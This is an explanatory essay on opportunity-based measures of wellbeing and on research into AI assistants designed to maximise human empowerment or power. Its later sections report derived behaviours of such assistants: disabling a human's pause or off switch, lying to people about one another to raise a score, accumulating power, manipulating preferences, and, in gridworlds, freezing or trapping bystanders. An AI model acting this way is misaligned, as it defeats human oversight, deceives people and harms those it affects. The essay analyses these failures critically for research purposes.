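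Sugden therefore proposes an opportunity criterion, by which it is good for a person to be able to satisfy whatever preferences she turns out to have. He addresses it to individual citizens, as something each might accept from her own point of view, and doesn't claim that everyone will. He thinks competitive markets do well by this standard, because sellers supply whatever people will pay for, whether or not the buyers have good reasons for wanting it.

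The hardest case for the criterion is one in which freedom leads to a sure loss. Sugden imagines Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and avoids it when he is happy, and his mood in each period is random.

| What Joe does | Value when unhappy | Value when happy |
|---|---|---|
| Does not buy a ticket | 0 | 0 |
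| Buys a ticket and sells it back | −1 | −1 |
| Buys a ticket and keeps it | 2 | −2 |

Suppose Joe is unhappy at first. He will buy a ticket, and there is an even chance that he will be happy in the next period and sell it back. He will then have lost £2 and have no ticket, which he regards as bad in either mood. A regulator could prevent this by banning either the purchase or the resale of tickets.

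| Rule | Expected value by unhappy Joe's ratings | Expected value by happy Joe's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Joe may buy and resell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joe may buy but not resell | 2 | −2 |
| Joe may not buy | 0 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe would do best under a ban on resale and happy Joe under a ban on purchase. No weighted average of their ratings makes freedom the best rule. If we think of Joe as two selves with different preferences, he seems to have no reason to want freedom.

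Sugden instead treats Joe as one continuing person who wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold. To show that this Joe can coherently value his freedom, Sugden compares the rules without using the numbers:

1. One outcome dominates another if Joe would rank it at least as high in every mood. Never buying dominates buying and reselling. Neither of these dominates keeping a ticket, nor does keeping a ticket dominate either of them, because Joe's ranking depends on his mood.
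2. One menu dominates another if, for every item on the second, the first has an item that dominates it. Once Joe has a ticket, being able to keep or sell it is therefore better than having to keep it.
3. The same rule applies to his original decision, with each later menu treated as an item. Being able to buy a ticket that he can resell is better than being able to buy one that he can't. That in turn is better than not being able to buy one at all.

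Joe's freedom therefore has value even though it may cost him £2. *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (Sugden, 2007) extends the result to decisions over many periods. The opportunity to make a series of reasonable choices has positive value even though those choices can lead to a sure loss.

This shows that the criterion is coherent, but not that it is a good guide to Joe's interests. If Joe faced the same offer repeatedly, he would buy and resell a quarter of the time and lose an average of 50p a round this way, or about £500 over a thousand rounds. He might still say he had done what he wanted, but he might also wish someone had closed the shop. Sugden allows exceptions for preferences that a person disowns on reflection, such as a drinker's wish to make important decisions while drunk.

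### Self-constraint and other objections

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the economist Christian Schubert (2015) says he thinks such exceptions are too important to set aside. He objects that Sugden's ideal of a responsible person, who identifies with whatever she will later want, leaves no room for self-constraint. Many people develop by restricting their future options. A student who wants to enjoy difficult novels, for example, might give away her television. Schubert would ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences, rather than whether they let people satisfy the ones they already have.

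Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning: A Reply to Christian Schubert*, answers that identifying with one's future preferences does not mean leaving them to chance. The student can cultivate a taste for novels, and so shape her later preferences, while leaving later decisions to her later self. He also doubts that learning new preferences is most people's main concern. For their weekly shopping, most people would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a small shop selling only unfamiliar products.

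Sugden accepts that some people want others to restrain them, for example from buying addictive products, and that his criterion may need changes to cover them. But he thinks such cases are exceptional. He also separates private self-control from public policy. In a market, people will be able to buy ways to restrain themselves, but also ways to escape those restraints. For a restraint to hold, the government may have to forbid the person from buying something she now wants because she once asked it to.

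Roberto Fumagalli defends preference satisfaction against Sugden in *Preferences versus Opportunities*. He argues that self-constraint is common, and that the choices people plan in advance often serve them better than the ones they make on the spot. He also questions whether more options are always good, since extra options can make decisions exhausting, expose people to addiction, or harm a group if each member becomes able to cheat the others. Sugden answers the worry about exhausting choices by pointing to the success of shops with enormous ranges, and to later research that failed to replicate a well-known experiment on jam. That answer does not apply to addiction or cheating.

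Opportunity is also hard to measure. Sugden says that one set of options offers more opportunity than another only if it contains everything in the other plus something else the person might want. Few policies meet this condition. The problem is clear in law. *Opportunity, not Welfare* (van Emmerick and Dold, 2022) recommends the opportunity criterion there because laws can change the preferences by which people judge them. It compares a rule that makes drivers pay for accidents only when they are negligent with one that makes them always pay. The negligence rule may look cheaper, but once it is in force, drivers may find injuring someone more distressing than they expected, and pedestrians may become more averse to walking.

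A preference theorist has to decide whether to judge the two rules by people's attitudes before or after these changes. An opportunity theorist avoids that question but has to compare the drivers' freedom to take fewer precautions with the pedestrians' freedom to walk safely. Neither freedom includes the other, so deciding which matters more requires a standard besides opportunity, and Fumagalli argues that such a standard is hard to specify without relying on preferences.

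The criterion is also weakest in cases like Paul's. Sugden designed it for people who don't mind that their preferences vary, such as a shopper who sometimes buys a cold drink. Joe can look back on both of his decisions as his own. But Paul the artist has thought carefully about the banker's values and rejected them. He may not regard the banker's opportunities as his own, and Sugden's argument couldn't persuade him unless he did.

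### Children and an open future

Young children do not yet have an adult's values to appeal to, so open options are a more natural target for them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that every child has a right to an open future. A child cannot yet exercise some adult rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, but Feinberg thought that other people can violate these rights in advance by making sure she will be unable to exercise them as an adult. He concluded that her parents and the government should hold these rights in trust for her.

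One of Feinberg's examples was an American court case about whether Amish parents could end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. A boy who leaves school at fourteen may be well prepared for life on an Amish farm, but he will find it much harder to become an engineer if he later wants to. Feinberg objects that someone else has made the choice for the boy, and this objection does not assume that engineering is a better life.

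The philosopher Claudia Mills objects that every upbringing closes some options. Limited time alone makes this unavoidable. Suppose a girl has 5,000 free hours before she turns eighteen, and a music college and a football academy each require about 4,000 hours of practice. If her parents divide the time equally to keep both options open, she will have 2,500 hours of practice in each and qualify for neither.

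Some options are also open only to people who grew up with them. A child who visits a church, a mosque and a temple may learn more about religion than a child raised devoutly in one faith, but she can't have a devout childhood later. Her parents have given her a wider choice of religions but closed off one way of being religious. Counting these options won't show which child has the more open future, for the same reason that it can't compare two towns' schools.

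A defender of Feinberg can give up the aim of keeping as many options open as possible. Parents might instead owe a child good health, an education that prepares her for a wide range of lives, and enough independence to leave the way of life they chose. This standard would still count against ending school at fourteen, and it would allow serious violin lessons. But the defender has to say which abilities every child needs, and the answer will look much like a list of basic goods or central capabilities. The list is easier to justify for a child than for an adult, because parents have to choose something for her and can't simply defer to her settled values.

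Parents also influence what their daughter comes to want. A girl who spends her childhood practising the violin is more likely to want a place at music college, so her parents cannot treat her future tastes as fixed and simply prepare for them.

### Conserving things for people with unknown tastes

Planners who act for later generations know even less about the people they serve. In 1953, American energy planners could have recognised that the country's priorities might change, but they could not have predicted how much weight it would give to the environment twenty years later.

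A simple model shows when this is a reason to conserve. Suppose a government can irreversibly flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would be worth 10 to the next generation whatever its tastes. The wild valley would be worth 18 if that generation loves wilderness and 0 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely.

| Decision today | If they love wilderness | If they do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
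| Build the dam | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the valley permanently | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Leave the decision to them | 18 | 10 | 14 |

If the government had to decide now, it should build the dam. But if it waits, the next generation can keep the valley or build the dam according to its own tastes. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as people living today lose no more than 4 units of benefits. Economists call this kind of gain from waiting quasi-option value, a term from work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the 1970s.

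This result depends on irreversibility as well as uncertainty about tastes. If a later generation could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, building it would close off no options. Permanent protection also does worse than waiting, because it prevents people who don't care about wilderness from using the valley in another way. The model supports avoiding irreversible decisions, which only sometimes requires conservation. A poor country that leaves its valley untouched may be unable to pay for schools, and its children will then lose other options.

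The numbers in the table also depend on a judgement about which tastes to plan for. Some future people might prefer a concrete landscape, but few planners would pave a forest to keep that option open. They might defend their refusal by saying that such a taste is unlikely. But if they would refuse even if it were likely, they are relying on a view about what is worth having.

### Commitments

In Kreps's model an extra option never makes a menu worse. Marriage and religious vows are hard to reconcile with this view, because people often value them partly for the options they close. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption and allow a person to prefer a shorter menu. She may expect to be tempted, find long menus hard to think about, or gain something from other people by binding herself.

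Suppose Mira would give up her job and move abroad with Tom only if she could rely on him to stay. If he can leave whenever he likes, she will keep her job and they will live apart. If he makes it hard for himself to leave, he loses one option but gains the life with Mira that he wants. A defender of open options can easily explain this case by saying that Tom has given up a minor option to get a better one, much as a borrower gives up the option of keeping the money to get a loan.

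A nun's vow is harder to explain this way, because she may not need it to persuade anyone or to resist temptation. For her, the vow gives her whole life to God, which she could not do while keeping every option open. Living in the convent and deciding each year to stay would be different, even if she never left.

In Sugden's analysis, an opportunity to constrain oneself has no value. The freedom to stay in the convent or leave dominates having to stay, so the opportunity to give up that freedom adds nothing. One could avoid this result by counting "staying under a vow" and "staying without one" as different outcomes. Staying under a vow would then be an option that the freedom to stay or leave does not include, so the opportunity to take the vow would have value. This seems the right description of what the nun wants. But it weakens the criterion, because an observer would have to know what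 an option means to a person before deciding whether a restriction has reduced her opportunities.

Paul might want a different kind of commitment, one that rules out business school. Suppose he is a struggling artist with a 20% chance of coming to love banking. If business school remains open to him, his prospects by the artist's ratings are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If he makes it impossible to attend but his tastes may change anyway, his prospects fall to 0.64, because he rates the life of an artist who longs to be a banker at zero. Closing the option helps only if it also helps preserve his tastes. If it were certain to preserve them, his prospects would rise to 0.80. He would therefore have good reason to turn down the place at business school if studying there was what would change him, but to keep it if the change might happen anyway.

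An adviser who aims only to keep options open will tell Paul to keep the place in both cases. She will also have trouble serving him once he has made a commitment. If he commits himself to art and she keeps renewing his application to business school in case he changes his mind, she is preserving an option he has chosen to give up. Yet if she stops and he later becomes desperate to leave art, he may reasonably ask why she let the place go. Laws that permit divorce respond to this risk in marriage. They protect people whose marriages become unbearable by making the commitment less binding for everyone, including couples who would have preferred no way out.

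## AI systems designed to widen people's options

An adviser who keeps Paul's place at business school open is still guessing what he might come to want. Some AI researchers hope to build assistants that help people without guessing what any particular person wants. Most research on AI assistance instead tries to infer what the user wants. In an assistance game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the AI system starts out unsure of the user's utility function and learns about it from her behaviour. This works only if she has a true utility function and her behaviour reveals it.

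Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's preferences change and that behaviour does not identify them. Suppose a household robot sees Nadia walk to the kitchen every morning. She may want coffee, company or the view from the window. She would take the same walk for any of these, so the robot can't learn which she wants by watching her walk for another month, and what she wants may change in that time. But clearing the boxes out of the hallway would help her whichever goal she has.

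An assistant of this kind still needs to know a good deal about people. To recognize that the boxes are in Nadia's way, the robot needs a model of how she would act if she wanted coffee and what would happen as a result. It does not need a belief about whether she wants coffee today.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. They borrowed it from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information it can carry. They treated the world as a channel from a person's actions, A, to a later state, S′:

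Empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, called mutual information, is how much learning her action reduces the observer's uncertainty. The maximum is taken over every way she might choose her actions, because the measure concerns what she could do rather than what she usually does.

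Suppose a person has four buttons that each open a different door. If she presses one at random, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open and has none after seeing which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, her empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. If every button opens a random door, it is zero.

Researchers first used empowerment to make single artificial agents explore. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani proposed that robots should protect and increase human empowerment instead of following the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Because empowerment is hard to compute, later projects approximated it. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) used the spread of places a person could end up in by moving at random, and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate empowerment.

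When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can produce. This is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule on another scale, and it has the same fault. Suppose an assistant can give a tenant one of two control panels. The first sets the hall light to any of 1,000 colours. The second turns the heating on or off and locks or unlocks the door. The first panel gives her about 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives 2, so an assistant that maximises empowerment will install the first, even if all she could ever want is to be warm and safe.

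Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this can happen to an unlimited extent. They compare empowerment with how likely a person is to attain each of her possible goals if she pursues it, and with what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens. If someone rewires the second panel so that every button does the wrong thing, the tenant never gets what she wants, but goal revelation stays at 2 bits because an observer who knows the wiring can still work out what she was trying to do.

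Their main theorem shows that a person who is very likely to attain her goals must also have high goal revelation, and that high goal revelation requires high empowerment. Neither implication holds in reverse, so high empowerment or high goal revelation does not guarantee that she is likely to attain her goals. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

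### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base their own measure on attaining goals and derive most of its formulas from explicit axioms. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Nadia is at the station by nine. For each goal g, the assistant estimates C(g), the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. C(g) is 1 once she has attained the goal. Before then, it is a discount factor times the average value of C(g) at the next step. With a factor of 0.99, a goal she is certain to attain in ten steps counts for about 0.90. The estimate allows for her mistakes because it uses a model of how she actually behaves.

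Individual power is then:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over all her possible goals

The axioms require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, so that two reliable goals count for more than four unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The table compares the result with empowerment in four simple situations.

| Situation | Sum of C(g)² | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
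| The same outcome follows whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| She can attain either of two goals for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She chooses between two pairs of goals, and a coin toss decides which goal in the pair she gets | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| She gets one of four goals at random whatever she does | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | −2 bits | 0 bits |

The measures give different results for the two coin tosses. She has a full bit of empowerment because she controls which coin is tossed, but no individual power because she can't count on attaining any goal she might have.

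Heitzig and Potham defend the exponent of 2 because it makes the scores symmetric. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits, and someone who gets one of four equally likely outcomes by chance has −2. The symmetry is elegant, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking is right. A patient who can choose between two treatments, each with two equally likely results, gets the same score as a patient with no choice and a single certain result. Many people would say the first patient has more say over what happens to her.

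The sum includes every goal on the list, whether or not the person has it. An assistant would count Paul's prospects in both art and banking before and after he changed his mind, and his score would change only if he became better or worse at pursuing one of them. Kreps's formula weights each possible taste by its probability, but here every goal counts equally, so the result depends on which goals the designer lists and how finely she divides them.

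### Many people and long periods

An assistant that works among several people needs to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use the following formula for the power of a group:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summing over all the people

The number ξ sets how much inequality counts against the total. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 4 bits between them. If each has 2 bits, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and P is 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the sum is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 and P is only 0.68.

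The formula also protects a person's last real choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1. Taking away one person's bit raises her term from 0.5 to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other person becomes. An assistant therefore could not justify her loss by what it gave the other person.

The protection weakens in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them loses her bit and the other two rise above 2 bits each, the sum falls below 1.5 and P goes up. Heitzig and Potham show that gains to k other people who also start with 1 bit each cannot make up for one person's loss of her only bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that setting, the assistant's score would depend almost entirely on the least powerful people.

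A similar formula combines power over time. In its simplest version, long-term power is:

L = −log₂ E[ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(t)) ], summing over all future times t

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, E is the average over possible futures, and η works across time periods as ξ does across people. Steady power therefore scores better than the same total concentrated in one period. Another parameter can make the assistant more averse to uncertain futures.

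The assistant chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(bQ), where Q is the long-term power that would follow the action and b sets how strongly the assistant maximises Q. If b is 5, the assistant is 32 times as likely to choose an action whose Q is 1 bit higher than another's, but only about 1.4 times as likely to choose one whose Q is a tenth of a bit higher. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, and an assistant that maximised Q without restraint might sacrifice whatever the formulas leave out.

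### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham work out how such an assistant would behave in several small games. In one game, the assistant decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Each option achieves a different goal, and her choices follow the Boltzmann model. If her rationality parameter is β and she has k options, she picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). The table gives the results when β is 3 and the exponent is 2.

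| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

Her power is greatest when she has (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about 19. An assistant that maximised empowerment would give her as many options as it could, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

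Nineteen options is still a strange recommendation for someone who will get what she wants only about half the time. More careful people would have roughly the same success rate, because the formula gives them longer menus. An exponent of 3 would shorten her menu to about 10 options and raise her success rate to about 70%. But if she only ever wants one of two dishes, even 10 options are too many, and an assistant that doesn't infer goals can't know which eight to remove.

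Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts with no information about a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those she seems to have. It could then reduce her options, but it would again depend on inferring her goals, which they set out to avoid. It would also need to forget old evidence about as fast as her goals change.

In another game, the assistant decides whether to ask for confirmation before it obeys an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, about 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The assistant therefore asks once and then obeys. It will also make binding commitments about its behaviour, for instance by labelling its buttons accurately, since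 people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

The results for off switches are more worrying. A pause button gives a person one more decision, worth 1 bit, but she loses the assistant's help while it is paused. Roughly, the assistant leaves the button working only if the probability that she pauses it at any step, multiplied by the number of bits its help is worth, is less than 1. In a numerical example where she has 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, it disables the button once that probability exceeds about 1 in 11. For most settings it also disables a button that would destroy it, because she would then lose its help permanently.

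An assistant that aims to increase human power and overestimates its own usefulness would be especially reluctant to let anyone pause it, yet people are most likely to want a pause when an assistant is wrong about something. A designer could forbid it to touch the pause button, but then it would accept a pause because of the extra rule rather than because of its aim.

Heitzig and Potham list other behaviours that people might not want. The assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them cooperate less well. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also move power from one person or period to another. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because the assistant would cause them only when they increase total human power as the formulas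 measure it. This defence depends on how good the formulas are, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

These results are derivations for idealised games, except those about false beliefs and growing machine power, which are conjectures about what the formulas imply. Neither paper reports a trial with people. The only experiment, in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, used a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The assistant did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help in a case where nearly any goal calls for the same help.

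### Training coding assistants to stop at decisions

Earlier work on empowering assistants had mostly used gridworlds or simple video games. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real users of software that suggests code while a programmer types. Its suggestions often start well but then commit the programmer to a design she did not want, which she has to find and undo.

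They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the future while she writes text that anyone could have predicted. An assistant should write that text for her and stop where she has a real decision to make. Their training method has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the next piece of the program is, then the next two pieces together, and so on.
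3. Find the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the model gives the next three pieces probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of about 0.86, and all three about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest two pieces and leave the third to the programmer. The method doesn't need user ratings or a guess about what the program is for.

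The predictability of a programmer's next word is only loosely related to her empowerment. The mutual information between that word and the later program can't be greater than the uncertainty about the word, so predictable words give her little influence, as Ellis and colleagues assume. But an unpredictable word can also give her little influence. For example, whether she calls a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict but doesn't change what the program does. A predictable choice can also be important to her. If most programmers would sort a list in the usual way, the assistant will do so too, even for a programmer who had a reason to do it differently.

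In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. One had the new training. The other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

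| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions that participants accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

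The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Seventeen of the 18 participants also said they had to delete the trained assistant's work less often.

These figures suggest only that people preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. They rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant. Based on the averages, they accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved more problems with either one. The threshold in this study was also much looser than in the example above. The assistant was trained on continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, because people in a pilot study had liked that version.

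A larger test with simulated programmers suggests that the training did more than shorten the suggestions, although shorter suggestions alone might explain the preference. Another language model acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding a few words of its own. With Gemma-3-27B-it, a larger model, as the programmer, it solved 17.6% of the problems using the trained version of the small Llama model, 6.4% using an untrained version limited to 10 tokens, and at most 7.0% using any alternative. In some other pairings, the programmer accepted the 10-token suggestions more often than the trained model's but solved fewer problems with them.

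Tests with a simulated programmer can't show whether a person would feel more in control, and the tasks were all competition puzzles with a fixed correct answer. Ellis and colleagues leave ordinary software for later work. A programmer writing ordinary software may change her mind halfway through about what she is building, which is why an assistant that doesn't infer goals was attractive in the first place.

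### People who are not the user

An assistant can widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander moved toward goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way, and the researchers trained it only to help the user.

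The study compared two objectives for an AI assistant, which were to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. It tested both objectives in each of 100 layouts generated for each of four kinds of assistant. It measured a person's empowerment by how much information her actions carried about where she would be three moves later. An assistant counted as disempowering a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the whole run was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

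| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

One assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing her did nothing for the user. The assistants that could freeze the bystander froze her when she tried to move near the user.

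Goal inference did as badly or worse in every row, and the difference was statistically significant for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with one inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop it. An assistant that maximises empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to stop her. This is some evidence for leaving goals out of the objective, although a rate of 27% is still concerning.

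They also ran a preliminary test of an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 other layouts in which people had to collect a key before they could use a goal. Maximising the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached her goals more often and the user less often.

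Gridworlds are good for finding out whether an objective can cause a certain kind of harm, and why. Yang and colleagues could keep a layout fixed and change only the objective, so they know that the objective made the difference, which nobody could do in a busy hospital ward. But the percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in real buildings. The program that generated the layouts deliberately started the user where boxes could trap her, and the rates might change if the assistant were compared with one that did nothing instead of one that acted at random. The simulated bystander also never adapts, while a real one would ask the robot to move, complain to its owner or take another route.

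The joint objective is flawed whatever the layout, because it adds the two scores, so giving the user 3 bits and the bystander 1 is as good as giving them 2 each. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups favours the equal division, and it counts everyone the assistant affects, whether or not they own it. It might therefore protect bystanders better, but their gridworld contained only one person, so they have not tested this. To use the formula, the assistant would need a model of what every passer-by can do, and a user who has paid for an assistant may not want one that gives a stranger's options the same weight as her own.

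## Does a fixed target remove the incentive to change what people want?

An assistant that takes no account of what Nadia wants seems to have no reason to change it. Defenders of objective lists and capabilities can make the same argument. An agent that aims to satisfy preferences can raise its score by making people easier to satisfy, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but an agent with a fixed target can't raise its score that way.

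The argument is sound, but it covers only one reason an agent might change people's preferences. The agent may also change them as a side effect of pursuing its target, or because people won't do what the target requires unless they want to. Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly enough to include both.

### The reluctant poet

Derek's AI assistant urges him to pursue his ambition of becoming a poet, but he comes to hate the life. Once he is a poet, he rates each step as one at −10. Suppose his earlier self would have rated each step as a poet at 5 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. After ten steps as a poet, an assistant that serves his initial preferences has scored 50, while Derek's ratings as a poet add up to −100.

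The assistant gains nothing from Derek's unhappiness, since it would score just as well if he loved being a poet. But it would not give up a single point to make him love it, and it would keep urging him on even if he rated the life at −1,000 a step. An objective list that gave enough weight to artistic achievement would lead to the same result.

Real-time reward, which counts a person's ratings at each moment, does better here because it counts Derek's later misery and so leaves him alone. But it also converts Bob, since it counts his later enthusiasm. Ignoring later preferences protects Bob from conversion but leaves Derek stuck as a poet.

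A fixed standard can also reward an agent for preventing change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot making soup together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. At first she cares only about the team's score and delivering finished dishes, but the more she handles onions, the more she likes doing so. A single onion would raise her taste for this work from 0 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. She would then choose to handle more onions and deliver fewer dishes, which is worse by her original tastes. A robot that serves those original tastes will therefore stop her from putting any onions in a pot, even when that would help the team.

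### Goods that people must choose

Functionings are what people actually do or are, so reaching a target defined by them often depends on people's cooperation. A city can filter its water without changing what anyone wants, but nobody can exercise on Diana's behalf, so an agent that aims at her fitness has a reason to make her want to exercise.

Carroll and colleagues use another example to criticise serving a person's initial preferences, but it also shows how a fixed target can go wrong. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This is a complete success by his original standard, but he now rates his situation at −5, down from −1. He still loses 1 point for missing his goal by one unit, and he loses another 4 for worrying.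 An agent that aimed at adequate hydration, with two units as the threshold, would have the same reason to frighten him.

Even ParetoUD, the cautious rule under which any possible self can veto a policy, recommends making Charlie anxious. Every possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The harm comes from having the higher aim, but under the rule each self rates only how much he drinks, given the aim he has. Carroll and colleagues regard this outcome as hard to assess, and better hydration may be worth some worry.

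The incentive to change what people want is stronger for goods that partly consist of an attitude. Friendship, which is on Fletcher's list, requires affection, so an agent trying to increase friendship must produce affection. This is often harmless, as when a teacher seats two shy children together. But if the target measures only friendships, the agent scores as well by making someone too lonely to be selective as by introducing people.

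### Abilities and beliefs

Aiming at capabilities weakens the incentive to change what people want. If Diana has the time, health and money to exercise, an agent with this target gets full credit even if she doesn't exercise. But her real opportunities also depend on her skills, her beliefs and how reliably she acts on her goals, so the agent still has a reason to change these.

Heitzig and Potham recognise one such incentive in their measure of human power, which depends on how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. If people's rationality varies with circumstances, an assistant that maximises this measure will favour circumstances in which they are more rational. Suppose a person chooses between two options according to the Boltzmann model. With a rationality parameter of 1, she has a 73% chance of picking the option that serves her goal and about 0.10 bits of power.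 With a parameter of 3, she has a 95% chance and 0.86 bits, although her options are the same.

Many things that would raise this score are welcome, such as good information or a night's sleep before a decision. But in the model, any choice other than the one that best serves a given goal counts as an error. A student trying out several subjects may therefore look like someone who keeps choosing badly, and an assistant could raise her score by making her more single-minded.

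Beliefs about other people are a more serious problem. Heitzig and Potham concede that their assistant might mislead people about one another, for example in dilemmas where the best outcome for the group is far from what people would choose if they predicted each other correctly.

Suppose two fishers share a lake. If both keep to a quota, each can attain any of four goals and has 2 bits of power. If both overfish, the lake collapses and each has 0 bits. Neither would retaliate if the other overfished, and if they knew this, both would overfish. An assistant could prevent the collapse by falsely telling each that the other would retaliate. With the inequality parameter at 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group gives the fishers a power of 1 bit if they believe the lie and −1 bit if they know the truth.

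Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between people's beliefs about how others will behave and the assistant's model of that behaviour. This would discourage the lie if the penalty were large enough to outweigh the 2 bits the assistant gains by lying. It would not cover false beliefs about other things, such as medicine or the assistant itself. If the assistant's model were wrong, the penalty would encourage the assistant to spread the model's mistakes.

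### Tastes that suit the menu

Targeting option value can directly reward an agent for changing people's preferences. Kreps's formula weights each possible taste by its probability, so an agent can raise a menu's value by making people more likely to have tastes that the menu suits.

Suppose a town has a business school but no art school, and a student is equally likely to end up wanting either. The school she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, so the town's menu has an expected value of 0.5. An adviser can't open an art school, but he praises business and raises the chance that the student will want business school to 0.9. The menu's value rises to 0.9 because he has changed what she is likely to want to fit what the town already offers. By the original probabilities, the menu is still worth 0.5.

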